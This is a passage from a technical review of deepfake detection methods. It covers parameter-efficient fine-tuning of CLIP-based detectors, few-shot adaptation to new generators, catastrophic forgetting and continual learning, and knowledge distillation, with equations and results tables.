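|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 91.9 | 82.0 | 89.9 | 88.4 |
| Prompts | 94.4 | 85.7 | 97.0 | 99.2 |
| Adapter | 88.9 | 70.3 | 98.3 | 99.1 |
| Everything | 98.5 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 99.9 |

Full fine-tuning was clearly the best method on commercial tools after training on ProGAN, but prompts and the adapter did about as well after training on Diff-Gen. Switching from ProGAN to Diff-Gen raised the adapter's score by almost 29 points, more than any difference between methods in the same column.

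The number of parameters a method trains is a poor guide to how many examples it needs. Jiang and colleagues compared methods with 320 real and 320 fake images from Diff-Gen. With CLIP's complete encoder, prompt tuning scored 89.7%, training the classifier alone 89.5%, full fine-tuning 87.9% and the adapter only 63.7%. After they removed CLIP's last block, full fine-tuning rose to 97.2%, well ahead of their own lighter method at 85.7%.

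### GenD: training only the normalisation layers

GenD, presented at the computer vision conference WACV in 2026, is the strongest case that light transfer learning can generalise. It trains only the normalisation layers and a linear classifier, about 0.03% of the parameters. It has versions for CLIP and two Meta encoders, Perception Encoder (PE) and DINOv3. Training takes a few hours on one A100 graphics processor.

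The detector takes the encoder's classification token $h$ and divides it by its length, $z = h/\lVert h\rVert$. All features then lie on the surface of a sphere, where only their direction matters. Training minimises three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{cross-entropy}} + \alpha L_{\text{align}} + \beta L_{\text{uniform}},$$

$$L_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{same class}}\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{uniform}} = \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{all pairs}}\, e^{-2\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2}.$$

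The second and third terms are a form of metric learning, which trains distances between features directly. The alignment term pulls items with the same label together. The uniformity term penalises close pairs, whatever their labels, and so spreads the features over the sphere. The CLIP version uses $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.5$.

Most of the benefit comes from training the normalisation layers. With CLIP, this raised the average AUC from 76.0% to 90.3%, and the sphere and the two extra terms together added 0.9 points. They added 0.4 points with PE and 0.3 with DINOv3.

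The GenD team trained three versions of its detector on FaceForensics++ and tested them on 14 other datasets from 2019 to 2025, averaging over five training runs. The three versions had average AUCs between 91.2% and 91.6%, about three points above Effort and Forensics Adapter. All three scored lowest on DeepSpeak v2, a 2025 dataset with six generators, with AUCs of 77.7% to 79.4%.

The team tuned GenD using validation videos from four of the test datasets: Celeb-DF++, FFIW and both versions of DeepSpeak. None of these videos appeared in the test, but the datasets were not entirely new to GenD, which weakens the comparison. The table therefore separates the published AUCs for these four datasets from the rest. The last column gives the share of fakes caught at a 1% false-alarm rate, averaged over all 14 datasets.

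| Detector | AUC, all 14 (%) | AUC, the four used for validation (%) | AUC, the other ten (%) | Fakes caught at 1% false alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forensics Adapter | 88.4 | 80.2 | 91.7 | 46.5 |
| Effort | 88.5 | 79.4 | 92.2 | 48.3 |
| GenD (CLIP) | 91.2 | 86.3 | 93.1 | 49.1 |
| GenD (PE) | 91.4 | 87.4 | 93.0 | 47.2 |
| GenD (DINOv3) | 91.6 | 85.7 | 94.0 | 49.5 |

Effort and Forensics Adapter also use CLIP, so GenD's CLIP version is the fairest one to compare with them. It leads Effort by 6.9 points on the four validation collections but by only 0.9 on the other ten. The four are harder on average, which leaves more room for differences, but using them for validation probably also widened GenD's lead. At a 1% false-alarm rate, all five detectors miss about half the fakes.

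### Paired videos and newer datasets

GenD trains on pairs, each a fake and the real video it was made from. To test whether pairing matters, the team drew 20 paired and 20 unpaired training sets from FaceForensics++. Each had the same real videos and the same number of fakes, but in the unpaired sets no fake shared its background with a real video. The average AUC on the 14 datasets was 90.0% with pairs and 85.3% without. On Celeb-DF v2, pairing raised the AUC from 81.0% to 91.5%. Pairs probably help because they leave the detector fewer irrelevant differences to exploit, such as the background. An operator who can run a new generator can create pairs with little effort by applying it to real videos already in the training set.

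Newer datasets are not steadily harder. GenD with CLIP averages about 92% on the eight datasets from 2019 to 2021 and about 90% on the six from 2022 to 2025. It scores 86.4% on DFDC, from Facebook's 2019 Deepfake Detection Challenge, but 99.6% on DFDM from 2022 and 97.8% on IDForge from 2024. The two 2025 datasets pull the newer group's average down, at 77.7% and 85.9%. Newer generators may still be harder to detect, because a dataset's release year is only a rough guide to how new its generators are.

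### What the benchmarks have in common

Most of the team's test datasets contain fakes made by blending a changed face into a real frame as the last step. *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* (Yermakov, Cech and colleagues, 2026), by the same four people who developed GenD, examines how much GenD and similar detectors depend on that step.

They replaced the fakes in nine datasets with self-blended images, each of which combines a real face with a slightly altered copy of itself. These images have a blending seam but contain nothing from a generator. GenD's PE version had never trained on self-blended images, but it still distinguished them from untouched faces with an average AUC of 97.6%. In another test, they made the face area of real videos 10% brighter, and GenD's AUC was above 96% when the brighter area had a sharp edge. When the edge was blurred, the brightness had to change by about 60%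 for GenD to reach a similar score.

Yermakov and colleagues also trained the PE encoder on FaceForensics++ with self-blended images added. Labelling these images as fake raised the average AUC on 15 datasets from 89.3% to 91.1%. Labelling them as real, so that a seam no longer indicated a fake, lowered it to 82.8%. Seams therefore account for a good part of the performance, but the detector can also use other traces, since 82.8% is far above chance.

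GenD's results show that a detector can generalise across many generators whose output goes through a similar blending step. They provide much less evidence about images or videos without a blending seam. The older detectors in the TwinD comparison, for instance, did much worse on wholly synthetic faces than on blended fakes. GenD also misses some partial edits. In the test by Peng and colleagues, which used a fixed threshold, it was close to chance on changes to one region of the face.

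GenD's closest rivals also perform poorly on recent talking-face generators. *FairTalking-Bench* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 existing detectors, without retraining them, on videos from eight such generators, five of which use diffusion. Effort had an AUC of 71.2% and Forensics Adapter 59.7%. The best score, 81.0%, came from a network trained on self-blended images, with 17.6 million parameters compared with Forensics Adapter's 435 million. The real videos and the portraits used to make the fakes came from different collections, so it is hard to say how much of the difficulty comes from the generators.

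GenD may also fail more often for some groups of people than for others. Among the 300 worst errors on about 60,000 test videos, the team found clusters of misclassified Black and Asian people, and of people wearing glasses. They did not measure error rates for each group, but the pattern suggests that an average AUC can hide serious differences between groups.

### Other ways to limit the change

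Effort uses singular value decomposition to split the encoder's weight matrices into sums of simple components ordered by size. It freezes the largest components, on the assumption that they hold most of the encoder's general knowledge, and trains only the rest.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-rank Orthogonal Subspace Intervention for Generalizable Face Forgery Detection*, take something away from the features instead. They found that 32 directions account for over 75% of the variation in CLIP's patch features, and argue that these mostly reflect identity and background. Their detector, SeLop, learns a matrix $Q$ of 32 perpendicular directions and removes them from the patch tokens $X$:

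$$X' = X(I-QQ^\top).$$

SeLop does this in the last 12 blocks, which requires training $12 \times 1{,}024 \times 32 = 393{,}216$ weights. To check what the method removes, Wang, Hu and colleagues fitted one classifier to the removed part of the features and another to the rest. On single frames from Celeb-DF v2, the AUC was 54.4% for the removed part and 90.1% for the rest, compared with 76.3% for unmodified CLIP. The removed part is of little use for detecting fakes, though this doesn't prove that it represents identity or background. The method is also sensitive to its settings. Removing 36 directions in 16 blocks instead of 32 in 12 lowered the AUC on DFDC from 85.3% to 71.3%.

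*Generalizable Face Forgery Detection via Separable Prompt Learning* (Yang, Wu and Li, 2026) combines LoRA with two sets of learned prompts, one meant to capture signs of forgery and the other the ordinary content of the image. An extra loss pushes the corresponding features apart. Without the prompts and the extra losses, the LoRA detector was only 1.2 points worse than the full method on average across four datasets.

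The next table compares these methods by AUC for whole videos. All the detectors use a CLIP encoder of the same size and were trained on FaceForensics++. DFD is Google's DeepFakeDetection dataset, and the last column covers eight face-swap generators from DF40. A dash means no comparable figure is available.

| Detector | Celeb-DF v2 (%) | DFD (%) | DFDC (%) | DF40 face swaps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
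| LoRA alone | 94.2 | 96.5 | 84.5 | – |
| GenD (CLIP) | 94.6 | 96.4 | 86.4 | – |
| Effort | 95.6 | 96.5 | 84.3 | 94.0 |
| Forensics Adapter | 95.7 | 97.2 | 87.2 | 94.9 |
| SeLop | 94.8 | – | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| Separable prompts | 96.0 | 97.2 | 86.6 | 97.6 |

The differences in the first three columns are too small to establish a ranking. On Celeb-DF v2, GenD's score had a standard deviation of 0.9 points across five runs, and the GenD team measured 93.2% for Effort's published model instead of 95.6%. The separable prompts have a clearer lead on the DF40 face swaps, but another result on face swaps doesn't show that the method would work on wholly synthetic faces.

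AdaptPrompt has the opposite strengths. It adds an adapter and learned prompts to a frozen CLIP and trains about 602,000 parameters. Its best version omits CLIP's last block, which seems to discard fine detail while matching images to text. When trained on Diff-Gen, it reaches a mean average precision of 98.6% across GANs, diffusion models and commercial tools. Without the prompts, average precision is just as high, but accuracy is 1.4 points lower. On two face-swap generators from FaceForensics++, AdaptPrompt reaches only 67.1% and 68.2%, whereas prompt tuning on ProGAN images gives 92.6% and 88.0%. It is also weaker on other images that show people, with an accuracy of 80.5%, compared with 96.5% when no people are visible. An operator who needs to check both altered faces and wholly generated pictures could not rely on either GenD or AdaptPrompt alone.

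### Several LoRA corrections for speech

One LoRA correction has to serve for every kind of fake. Laakkonen and colleagues therefore gave each corrected matrix several, which they call experts, and a small router that decides how much weight each receives for a given input:

$$h = W_0x + \sum_i G_i(x)A_iB_ix.$$

The weights $G_i(x)$ depend on the input. A sparse version uses only the two experts with the highest weights, and a dense version uses all of them. The design is meant to let different experts learn different traces, although they are trained without labels for which generator made each recording.

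Training used ASVspoof 2019 LA, and testing used that dataset's evaluation set and five other collections. The average EER was 9.00% with a frozen encoder, 10.18% with a single rank-4 LoRA and 8.22% with a single rank-8 LoRA. The best mixture, a dense one with three rank-8 experts, reached 6.08%. The paper gives an average of 8.55% for full fine-tuning, but the six scores in its results table average 9.55%, which would make full fine-tuning worse than the frozen encoder.

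The 6.08% is the best result from 12 mixtures, each trained once. In the original runs on ASVspoof 5, this mixture had an EER of 16.75%, against 21.05% for a single rank-8 LoRA. But over five runs with different seeds, the mixture averaged 18.81% and the single LoRA 16.17%, both with standard deviations of about 2.6 points. The mixture often did slightly better on the other collections, but the five-run results don't support an advantage as large as the original averages suggest.

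## Fine-tuning on samples from a new generator

The most direct way to adapt a detector to a new generator is to fine-tune it on labelled fakes from that generator, and a few examples can make a large difference. In *Harnessing CLIP and DINO*, Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 8,807 face images from eight recent generators, including GPT-image2, FLUX.2-max and Grok-Imagine. Detectors trained on older datasets had AUCs between 32.8% and 60.0% on these images. The team's own detector, UCF-Net, which applies LoRA to CLIP and DINOv2 encoders, reached an AUC of 91.4% after fine-tuning on five fakes from each generator and an equal number of real images, and 98.8% with 100 fakes from each.

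The real test images came from existing datasets, while the fakes came directly from the new generators, so UCF-Net may partly have learned to recognise differences in processing. The test also covered only the eight generators that supplied the examples, and the fine-tuned detector could still fail on images from a ninth.

### The steps

1. Collect and label samples. If the generator is public, run it on real videos from the existing training set. Check fakes found in circulation against the original source or a fact-checker's report. Put all frames from one video on the same side of the split between training and test data.
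2. Match the real items to the fakes. Use about as many of them, from the same kinds of source, and crop and compress both in the same way.
3. Choose which parameters to train, and set a learning rate well below that of the original training. Aneja and Nießner (2020), in *Generalized Zero and Few-Shot Transfer for Facial Forgery Detection*, lowered it from 0.001 to 0.00001.
4. Mix in old training data, so that the detector keeps seeing fakes from earlier generators.
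5. Retest on the new generator and on the earlier ones, using items that played no part in training.
6. Reset the threshold on labelled items from old and new sources together, because fine-tuning shifts the scores.

Some operators with very few samples may prefer not to train. *Leveraging Failed Samples* (2025) describes a detector that stores the CLIP features of the labelled samples and uses them to classify new images. Another option is a meta-learning method such as ProtoMAML.

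### Two early few-shot detectors

In 2018, fine-tuning for a new kind of forgery usually took a large amount of new data. Cozzolino, Thies and colleagues (2018), in *ForensicTransfer*, wanted to manage with a handful of images. Their detector first filters an image to bring out fine detail. An encoder then turns it into a list of features, half of them reserved for real images and half for fakes. The activation of each half is the average size of its $K_c$ features $h_{c,j}$,

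$$a_c(x) = \frac{1}{K_c}\sum_{j=1}^{K_c} |h_{c,j}|, \qquad c \in \{\text{real}, \text{fake}\},$$

and the half with the higher activation gives the verdict. Training pushes the activation of the correct half towards 1 and that of the other towards 0. A decoder must also rebuild the filtered image from the correct half alone. This is meant to preserve information that the first generator doesn't require but a later one might.

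Cozzolino and colleagues tested detectors on five pairs of related methods for generating or altering images, training on one method and testing on the other. Without any images from the second method, Xception was right between 50.0% and 58.8% of the time, and ForensicTransfer between 70.6% and 90.5%. Fine-tuning on four CycleGAN examples raised ForensicTransfer's accuracy on CycleGAN images above 90%. For one method of inpainting (filling in part of a picture), two examples were enough. When moving from Face2Face to FaceSwap, both detectors needed about 100 images to pass 90%, and by then Xception was almost as accurate as ForensicTransfer.

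Using more generators in the original training also helped. Without any CycleGAN examples, accuracy on CycleGAN was 77.3% after training on StarGAN, 83.7% after training on Glow and 92.3% after training on both.

Aneja and Nießner addressed the problem two years later with Deep Distribution Transfer (DDT). DDT represents each image as a bell-shaped distribution of features, with one fixed target distribution for real images and another for fakes. Fine-tuning pulls new fakes towards the same target as the old ones. To increase variety, Aneja and Nießner also joined half of a new face to half of an old one with the same label. The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning on different numbers of images, averaged over ten runs. Dessa is a small collection of celebrity and politician deepfakes.

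| From → to | Method | No images (%) | 5 images (%) | 100 images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralTextures → Deepfakes | Plain classifier | 68.5 | 74.1 | 80.1 |
| | ForensicTransfer | 75.8 | 81.9 | 87.3 |
| | DDT | 78.8 | 83.6 | 90.0 |
| Deepfakes → NeuralTextures | Plain classifier | 57.8 | 65.7 | 69.3 |
| | ForensicTransfer | 62.9 | 69.6 | 76.2 |
| | DDT | 64.1 | 74.6 | 80.6 |
| FaceForensics++ → Dessa | Plain classifier | 64.9 | 73.7 | 78.0 |
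| | ForensicTransfer | 69.4 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| | DDT | 74.3 | 79.6 | 84.8 |

The first five images often helped as much as the next 95. Joining old and new faces helped modestly. With 100 Deepfakes images, it raised the plain classifier from 76.3% to 80.1% and DDT from 87.7% to 90.0%. Even with 100 images, every method was still far from reliable on NeuralTextures. The few-shot curves in both papers cover only the new generator, so they don't show how much accuracy the detectors lost on the old one.

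### Fine-tuning on fakes in circulation

An operator often has to detect fakes from many unknown generators at once. Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a test for this, *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, from material that social media users and visitors to the detection site TrueMedia.org flagged as suspicious in 2024. It has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. They tested nine open-source detectors, then fine-tuned each on 60% of the data and tested it on the other 40%.

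| Detector | Material | AUC on its original test data | AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 | AUC after fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | Video | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 75 |
| FTCN | Video | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 65 |
| Styleflow | Video | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 53 |
| AASIST | Audio | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 84 |
| RawNet2 | Audio | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 82 |
| P3 | Audio | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 86 |
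| UFD | Images | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 63 |
| DistilDIRE | Images | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 61 |
| NPR | Images | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 58 |

Chandra and colleagues report an average fall in AUC of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although their own video scores give a fall of about 41%. Fine-tuning recovered much of the loss for audio, some of it for video and almost none for images. After fine-tuning, UFD labelled every image fake, so its 63% accuracy was just the share of fakes in the test set. The paper's text names 63% as the best accuracy among the three image detectors, although it also reports an accuracy of 69% and an AUC of 0.73 for NPR. Chandra and colleagues attribute the poor image results to the small training set, which was 60% of the collection, or fewer than 1,200 images.

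The best commercial detectors did somewhat better, with accuracies of 78% on video, 89% on audio and 86% on images. The audio scores may be too high, because when the labelling team could not trace a recording's source, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of synthesis and at least two commercial detectors had flagged it.

All of these results are below the 90% accuracy that Chandra and colleagues estimate for human analysts. They based that estimate on two labellers disagreeing less than 10% of the time, not on a comparison with known answers. The labellers could search for the original recording and read fact-checkers' reports, while the detectors had only the file. The 90% is therefore a rough guide to how reliable the labels are, and a weaker one to how well a person could judge the same file unaided.

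Before fine-tuning, GenConViT and FTCN were on average 21.3 points less accurate on videos that looked diffusion-generated than on others. Fine-tuning reduced this gap to 5.4 points. But the fine-tuned video detectors were still 35.5 points less accurate when the manipulation lay outside the face, and 16.9 points less accurate when only some of the faces were fake. Background music lowered the accuracy of the fine-tuned audio detectors by 17.9 points. These detectors are designed for fake faces or clean voices, and training on more samples does not change that design.

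### Why fine-tuning erases old skills

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of accuracy on old data after training on new data. Let $L_{\text{new}}$ be the average loss on the new samples and $L_{\text{old}}$ the average loss on the old training data. One step of plain fine-tuning, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the parameters from $\theta$ to

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{new}}(\theta).$$

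For a small step, the effect on the old loss is approximately

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta') \approx L_{\text{old}}(\theta) - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{old}}(\theta)^\top \nabla L_{\text{new}}(\theta).$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and the old loss falls too, but if they point in opposing directions, the old loss rises. $L_{\text{new}}$ does not counteract this rise because it does not include the old data.

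Suppose the old fakes have more fine-grained noise than real images and the new fakes have less. Fine-tuning on the new fakes alone teaches the detector that a lack of noise means "fake", so it then gives the old fakes a lower fake score than real images.

Right after the original training, $\nabla L_{\text{old}}$ is close to zero, so the first steps do little harm. Once the parameters have moved by $\delta$ from their old values $\theta^*$, the old loss is roughly

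$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta^* + \delta) \approx L_{\text{old}}(\theta^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta,$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the old loss. The damage grows with the square of the distance and is worst in directions where the old loss curves steeply. That is one reason to use a low learning rate and stop early.

Detectors differ widely in how much accuracy they lose on their original training data after fine-tuning. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Face-D²CL*, trained two recent detectors on FaceForensics++ and then fine-tuned them on 25 fake videos from DFDCP, the preview version of DFDC. The accuracy of DFFreq, which uses frequency patterns, fell from 99.7% to 38.7% on FaceForensics++. Zhang and colleagues chose a separate decision threshold for each dataset, so a misplaced threshold cannot explain the drop. The accuracy of DFD-FCG, which adapts a large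 pre-trained encoder, fell only from 99.7% to 99.5%.

Forgetting can build up over a longer series of updates. Das, Böse and colleagues (2026), in *Time to Fake It*, trained an image transformer on fakes from 11 sources in order of release. With plain fine-tuning, its average accuracy on the sources used so far fell to 46.6% by the fifth source. Retraining on all accumulated data each time kept accuracy close to 99%.

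### Replay, penalties and separate modules

Detectors usually learn to recognise new fakes easily. In *Generalizable and Adaptive Continual Learning Framework for AI-generated Image Detection* (2026), all but one of the existing update methods reached nearly 100% on each new task. The methods differ mainly in how well they preserve the detector's earlier abilities.

Replay stores some old items and includes them in each update, so that training minimises

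$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda L_{\text{stored}}(\theta).$$

With replay, the gradient includes a term that helps preserve the detector's earlier abilities, to the extent that the stored items represent them. If all the old data is kept and replayed, this becomes retraining on the full dataset. In experiments by Das and colleagues, two replay methods ended with an average accuracy of about 88%. Replay requires the operator to keep old recordings, which takes up storage and may be a problem if they show private people.

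A penalty on changing important weights needs no stored recordings. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

to the new loss. Here $F_i$ is the average squared gradient, with respect to weight $i$, of the log-probability that the detector gives to the correct label on old data. It is large for weights that strongly affect the old verdicts. In effect, EWC replaces the matrix $H$ with one number per weight, which is a crude approximation when weights work together or have moved far. Das and colleagues found that it lost much of its earlier accuracy.

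The third remedy leaves the old parameters unchanged and trains a small module for each new domain. Das and colleagues got their best result, about 93%, with SOYO, which learns separate prompts for different domains. For speech, *Traceback Translators Against Forgetting in Continual Fake Speech Detection* (2026) places a small trainable translator inside a frozen classifier. Separate modules preserve performance on earlier domains well, but the detector must select the right module for a recording of unknown origin.

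Some methods use distillation to preserve what the detector has already learned, as *Preserving Knowledge across Space and Time for Continual Video Deepfake Detection* (2026) does for video. *DECODE* (2026) argues that most methods protect only the features, although forgetting also damages the stage that classifies them. Its method, which treats the two separately, averaged 99.4% accuracy across 19 groups of generated images, lost only 0.4 points on earlier groups, and reached 95.4% on 11 unseen generators.

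Das and colleagues also measured how performance differed by age, gender and skin tone. When accuracy fell, the differences between groups were usually larger, and updates seldom reduced them. A group's small share of the training data did not fully explain the pattern. The retest in step 5 should therefore include error rates for different groups, if the operator has the labels to calculate them.

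### Face-D²CL: repeated updates without stored recordings

Face-D²CL combines a penalty with a restriction on the direction of each update. It gives a shared CLIP encoder three versions of each face: the image itself and two reconstructions that emphasise fine detail and frequency patterns. Each version has its own LoRA correction, which stays in use through all updates.

The penalty is a form of EWC that calculates the importance of each weight separately for real and fake items and averages the two. This gives both classes equal influence even when one has more training examples. The penalty applies to the classifier and the modules that extract the frequency features.

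For the LoRA corrections, Zhang and colleagues store an average direction $h$ of past gradients and remove the part of each new gradient $g$ that lies along it:

$$\tilde g = g - \frac{g^\top h}{\lVert h\rVert^2}\,h.$$

The remaining step is perpendicular to $h$, so its first-order effect on the old loss would be zero if $h$ were the old gradient. But with several old datasets, a step perpendicular to their average direction may still raise the loss on one of them. The formula also removes movement along $h$ that would have lowered the old loss.

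Zhang and colleagues used two sequences of four updates. The first used FaceForensics++, DFDCP, DFD and Celeb-DF v2, in that order, with only 25 fake videos from each dataset after FaceForensics++. The second kept the same real data throughout and added fakes from a reenactment generator, a face-swap generator and StyleGAN3, which synthesises whole faces. Forgetting in the table is calculated from the published results as the average drop in accuracy on the first three datasets, from when each was first learned to the end of the sequence.

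| Detector | Protection | Accuracy, first sequence (%) | Forgetting, first sequence (points) | AUC, second sequence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFFreq | None | 75.6 | 23.3 | 84.4 |
| DFIL | Replay and distillation | 79.5 | 10.5 | 93.8 |
| SAIDO | Projected gradients | 91.6 | −0.1 | 80.4 |
| DFD-FCG | None | 95.6 | 0.7 | 90.6 |
| SUR-LID | Replay | 95.9 | 0.1 | 87.2 |
| Face-D²CL | Penalty and projected gradients | 96.7 | 0.9 | 98.6 |

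In the first sequence, DFD-FCG had no protection against forgetting, yet it forgot slightly less than Face-D²CL. Face-D²CL was about one point more accurate, but that lead is no larger than the standard deviation of 1.0 point that Zhang and colleagues measured across five runs of their method. The choice of detector can evidently matter as much as a special method of updating it.

Face-D²CL has a much clearer lead in the second sequence, but some of the competing results are hard to explain. After training on FaceForensics++ alone, DFFreq has an accuracy of 99.7% on that dataset in the first sequence but an AUC of only 57.0% in the second. Some low averages also have little to do with forgetting. SUR-LID, for example, failed to learn the face-swap generator in the first place, with an AUC that never rose above 66%.

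In Face-D²CL, the penalty did most to prevent forgetting. Removing the penalty increased forgetting from 0.7 to 13.3 points. Removing the restriction on gradients left forgetting about the same, at 0.5 points, but lowered accuracy from 98.8% to 95.9%. In a longer sequence of eight updates, Face-D²CL averaged 94.6% accuracy, compared with 93.8% for SAIDO and 90.2% for SUR-LID.

After the first sequence, Zhang and colleagues also tested the detectors on DF40 and two other datasets absent from training. Face-D²CL had the highest average AUC, at 87.6%, followed by SAIDO at 79.7%. DFD-FCG scored only 72.4% despite having forgotten so little, which shows that a detector can retain what it learned earlier and still do less well than others on new generators.

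### One detector for many known domains

The accuracies in the first Face-D²CL sequence use a separate threshold for each dataset, but an operator who receives a file of unknown origin has to use one threshold for all files. *A Sanity Check for Multi-In-Domain Face Forgery Detection in the Real World* (Cheng, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a single detector can serve many domains under that constraint, even when it has trained on all of them.

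Suppose a detector scores real faces 0.1 and fakes 0.4 in one dataset, and real faces 0.6 and fakes 0.9 in another, with equal numbers in all four groups. The AUC is 1 on each dataset but 0.75 on the two combined, because the fakes in the first score lower than the real faces in the second. No single threshold classifies more than 75% of the combined faces correctly.

Cheng and colleagues trained ten existing detectors on FaceForensics++, Celeb-DF, DFDCP and WildDeepfake together. They tested the detectors frame by frame, without identifying the source dataset. The best detector, Effort, had an AUC of 89.5% on all the data combined but an average accuracy of only 78.4%. The table compares Effort with a version that uses their own method, DevDet.

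| Dataset | Effort: fakes correct (%) | Effort: real correct (%) | DevDet: fakes correct (%) | DevDet: real correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 92.4 | 73.1 | 93.2 | 85.5 |
| Celeb-DF | 98.5 | 52.1 | 98.6 | 76.7 |
| DFDCP | 84.2 | 73.1 | 86.9 | 89.8 |
| WildDeepfake | 65.5 | 88.2 | 82.1 | 87.0 |

Effort flagged almost half the real faces in Celeb-DF as fake and missed about a third of the fakes in WildDeepfake. Raising the threshold would flag fewer real faces but miss more fakes, so step 6 of the procedure could not have fixed both problems.

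DevDet changes the image before the detector sees it. A second network produces a faint pattern $\delta(x)$ and adds it to the image:

$$\tilde x = x + \epsilon(x)\,\delta(x).$$

It learns this pattern from fakes the detector had mistaken for real and real images the detector had classified easily. The pattern should make the missed fakes look more fake without changing how the real images are classified. The strength $\epsilon(x)$ is higher for images that resemble the missed fakes. Cheng and colleagues then fine-tune the detector on the altered images. Average accuracy rose to about 87.5%, and the AUC on the combined data rose to 93.3%.

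They also trained on a wider collection, adding four generators from DF40 and two from Celeb-DF++. DevDet raised average accuracy from 84.9% to 90.5%, but this was measured only on fakes. A detector that flagged everything as fake would score 100%, so the result doesn't show whether false alarms increased.

Cheng and colleagues argue that a real-or-fake classifier is quick enough to retrain on all the data, and that sequential updates save too little time to justify the forgetting. Das and colleagues support this argument with near-perfect accuracy after retraining on everything. Training time still depends on the detector, and Zou and colleagues needed about 40 hours on eight graphics cards to train theirs on 2.2 million images. Full retraining is also impossible for operators who have a published detector without its training data, or who are not allowed to keep old recordings. Protections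 against forgetting are still useful in those cases.

Neither approach solves the problem of detecting fakes from the next generator. DevDet hardly changed Effort's accuracy on three datasets absent from training. Accuracy went from 80.5% to 79.4% on DF40, from 67.6% to 68.7% on DiffusionFace and from 77.0% to 77.7% on Celeb-DF++.

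## Knowledge distillation: smaller detectors and retained skills

Developers of deepfake detectors use knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns from a teacher, to compress detectors and to limit forgetting during updates. In compression, a large detector teaches a small one that can run on a phone. In an update, the old detector teaches a copy of itself while the copy trains on fakes from a new generator. The teacher is normally the better detector in compression, but in an update it has never seen the new fakes, so a student that follows it too closely will fail to learn them.

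### The distillation loss

A detector can produce two scores for each item, one for "fake" and one for "real", and convert them to probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, divided the scores $z_i$ by a temperature $T$ first:

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A higher temperature makes differences between the teacher's confident predictions easier to see. Suppose the teacher gives one image a score of 4 for "fake" and 1 for "real", and gives a second image scores of 8 and 1. At temperature 1, their probabilities of being fake are 95% and 99.9%, a difference of about 5 points. At temperature 4, the probabilities are 68% and 85%, a difference of 17 points.

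The student's loss has a label term and a teacher term:

$$L = (1-w)\,H\big(y,\,q^{(1)}\big) + w\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(T)}\,\|\,q^{(T)}\big).$$

Here $H$ is the cross-entropy with the correct label $y$, $q$ is the student's probabilities, and $w$ weights the teacher term. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the teacher's and student's probabilities match and grows as they diverge. Gradients from the teacher term shrink as the temperature $T$ rises, and the factor $T^2$ compensates. For unlabelled items, only the teacher term remains.

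If the student gives the same image scores of 2 and 1, both terms push the gap between the scores up. When the gap reaches 3, matching the teacher's, the teacher term is zero, and if the gap grows larger, that term pulls it back down. The label term keeps pushing the gap up however confident the student already is.

Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained on labels alone made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's outputs at temperature 20, it made 74.

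### Why two classes carry little information

With ten digits, the teacher's output shows which wrong answers it considers plausible, for example that a particular 2 looks somewhat like a 3. A deepfake detector has only one wrong answer. Its two probabilities add up to 100% and depend only on the gap between the two scores, so the teacher adds a single number per item. At high temperatures, the teacher term is approximately

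$$\tfrac{1}{8}\,(g_S-g_T)^2,$$

where $g_S$ and $g_T$ are the student's and the teacher's gaps. That number shows how strongly the teacher classified an image as fake, but not whether a blending seam or a grid pattern was responsible.

Many methods therefore match features as well. If $h_T$ and $h_S$ are the two networks' features for the same item, the student minimises

$$L_{\text{features}} = \lVert h_T - Wh_S\rVert^2,$$

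where $W$ is a trainable matrix that converts the student's features to the teacher's size. This transfers many numbers per item, though some of them may have nothing to do with detecting fakes.

On ordinary photographs, feature matching sometimes works better than output matching. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2020), in *Subclass Distillation*, grouped ten kinds of animals and vehicles into two arbitrary classes. A small network classified 89.1% of images correctly when trained on labels alone and 90.1% with distillation, whether it matched outputs or features. On a similar task, *Linear Projections of Teacher Embeddings for Few-Class Distillation* (2024) reports 95.4% with labels alone, 95.8% with output matching and about 96.5% with feature matching.

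Müller and colleagues got a larger gain, 2.3 points, by having the teacher learn five subclasses within each class and training the student to match them. *Subclass Knowledge Distillation with Known Subclass Labels* (2022) instead used known subclasses to classify growths in the colon, and raised the F1 score (a measure that combines precision with the share of positives found) by 2.1 points. Deepfake datasets often record which generator made each fake, and these records could serve as subclass labels.

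### Compressing an image detector

In *A Brief Review for Compression and Transfer Learning Techniques in DeepFake Detection*, Karathanasis, Violos and colleagues (2025) compared ten set-ups. The baseline was a plain convolutional network of the VGG type with about 4.5 million parameters. Three set-ups compressed it:

- Pruning deleted the weights with the smallest absolute values and then fine-tuned the rest.
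- Distillation trained a smaller student from scratch.
- Quantisation stored some of the weights as 8-bit instead of 32-bit numbers.

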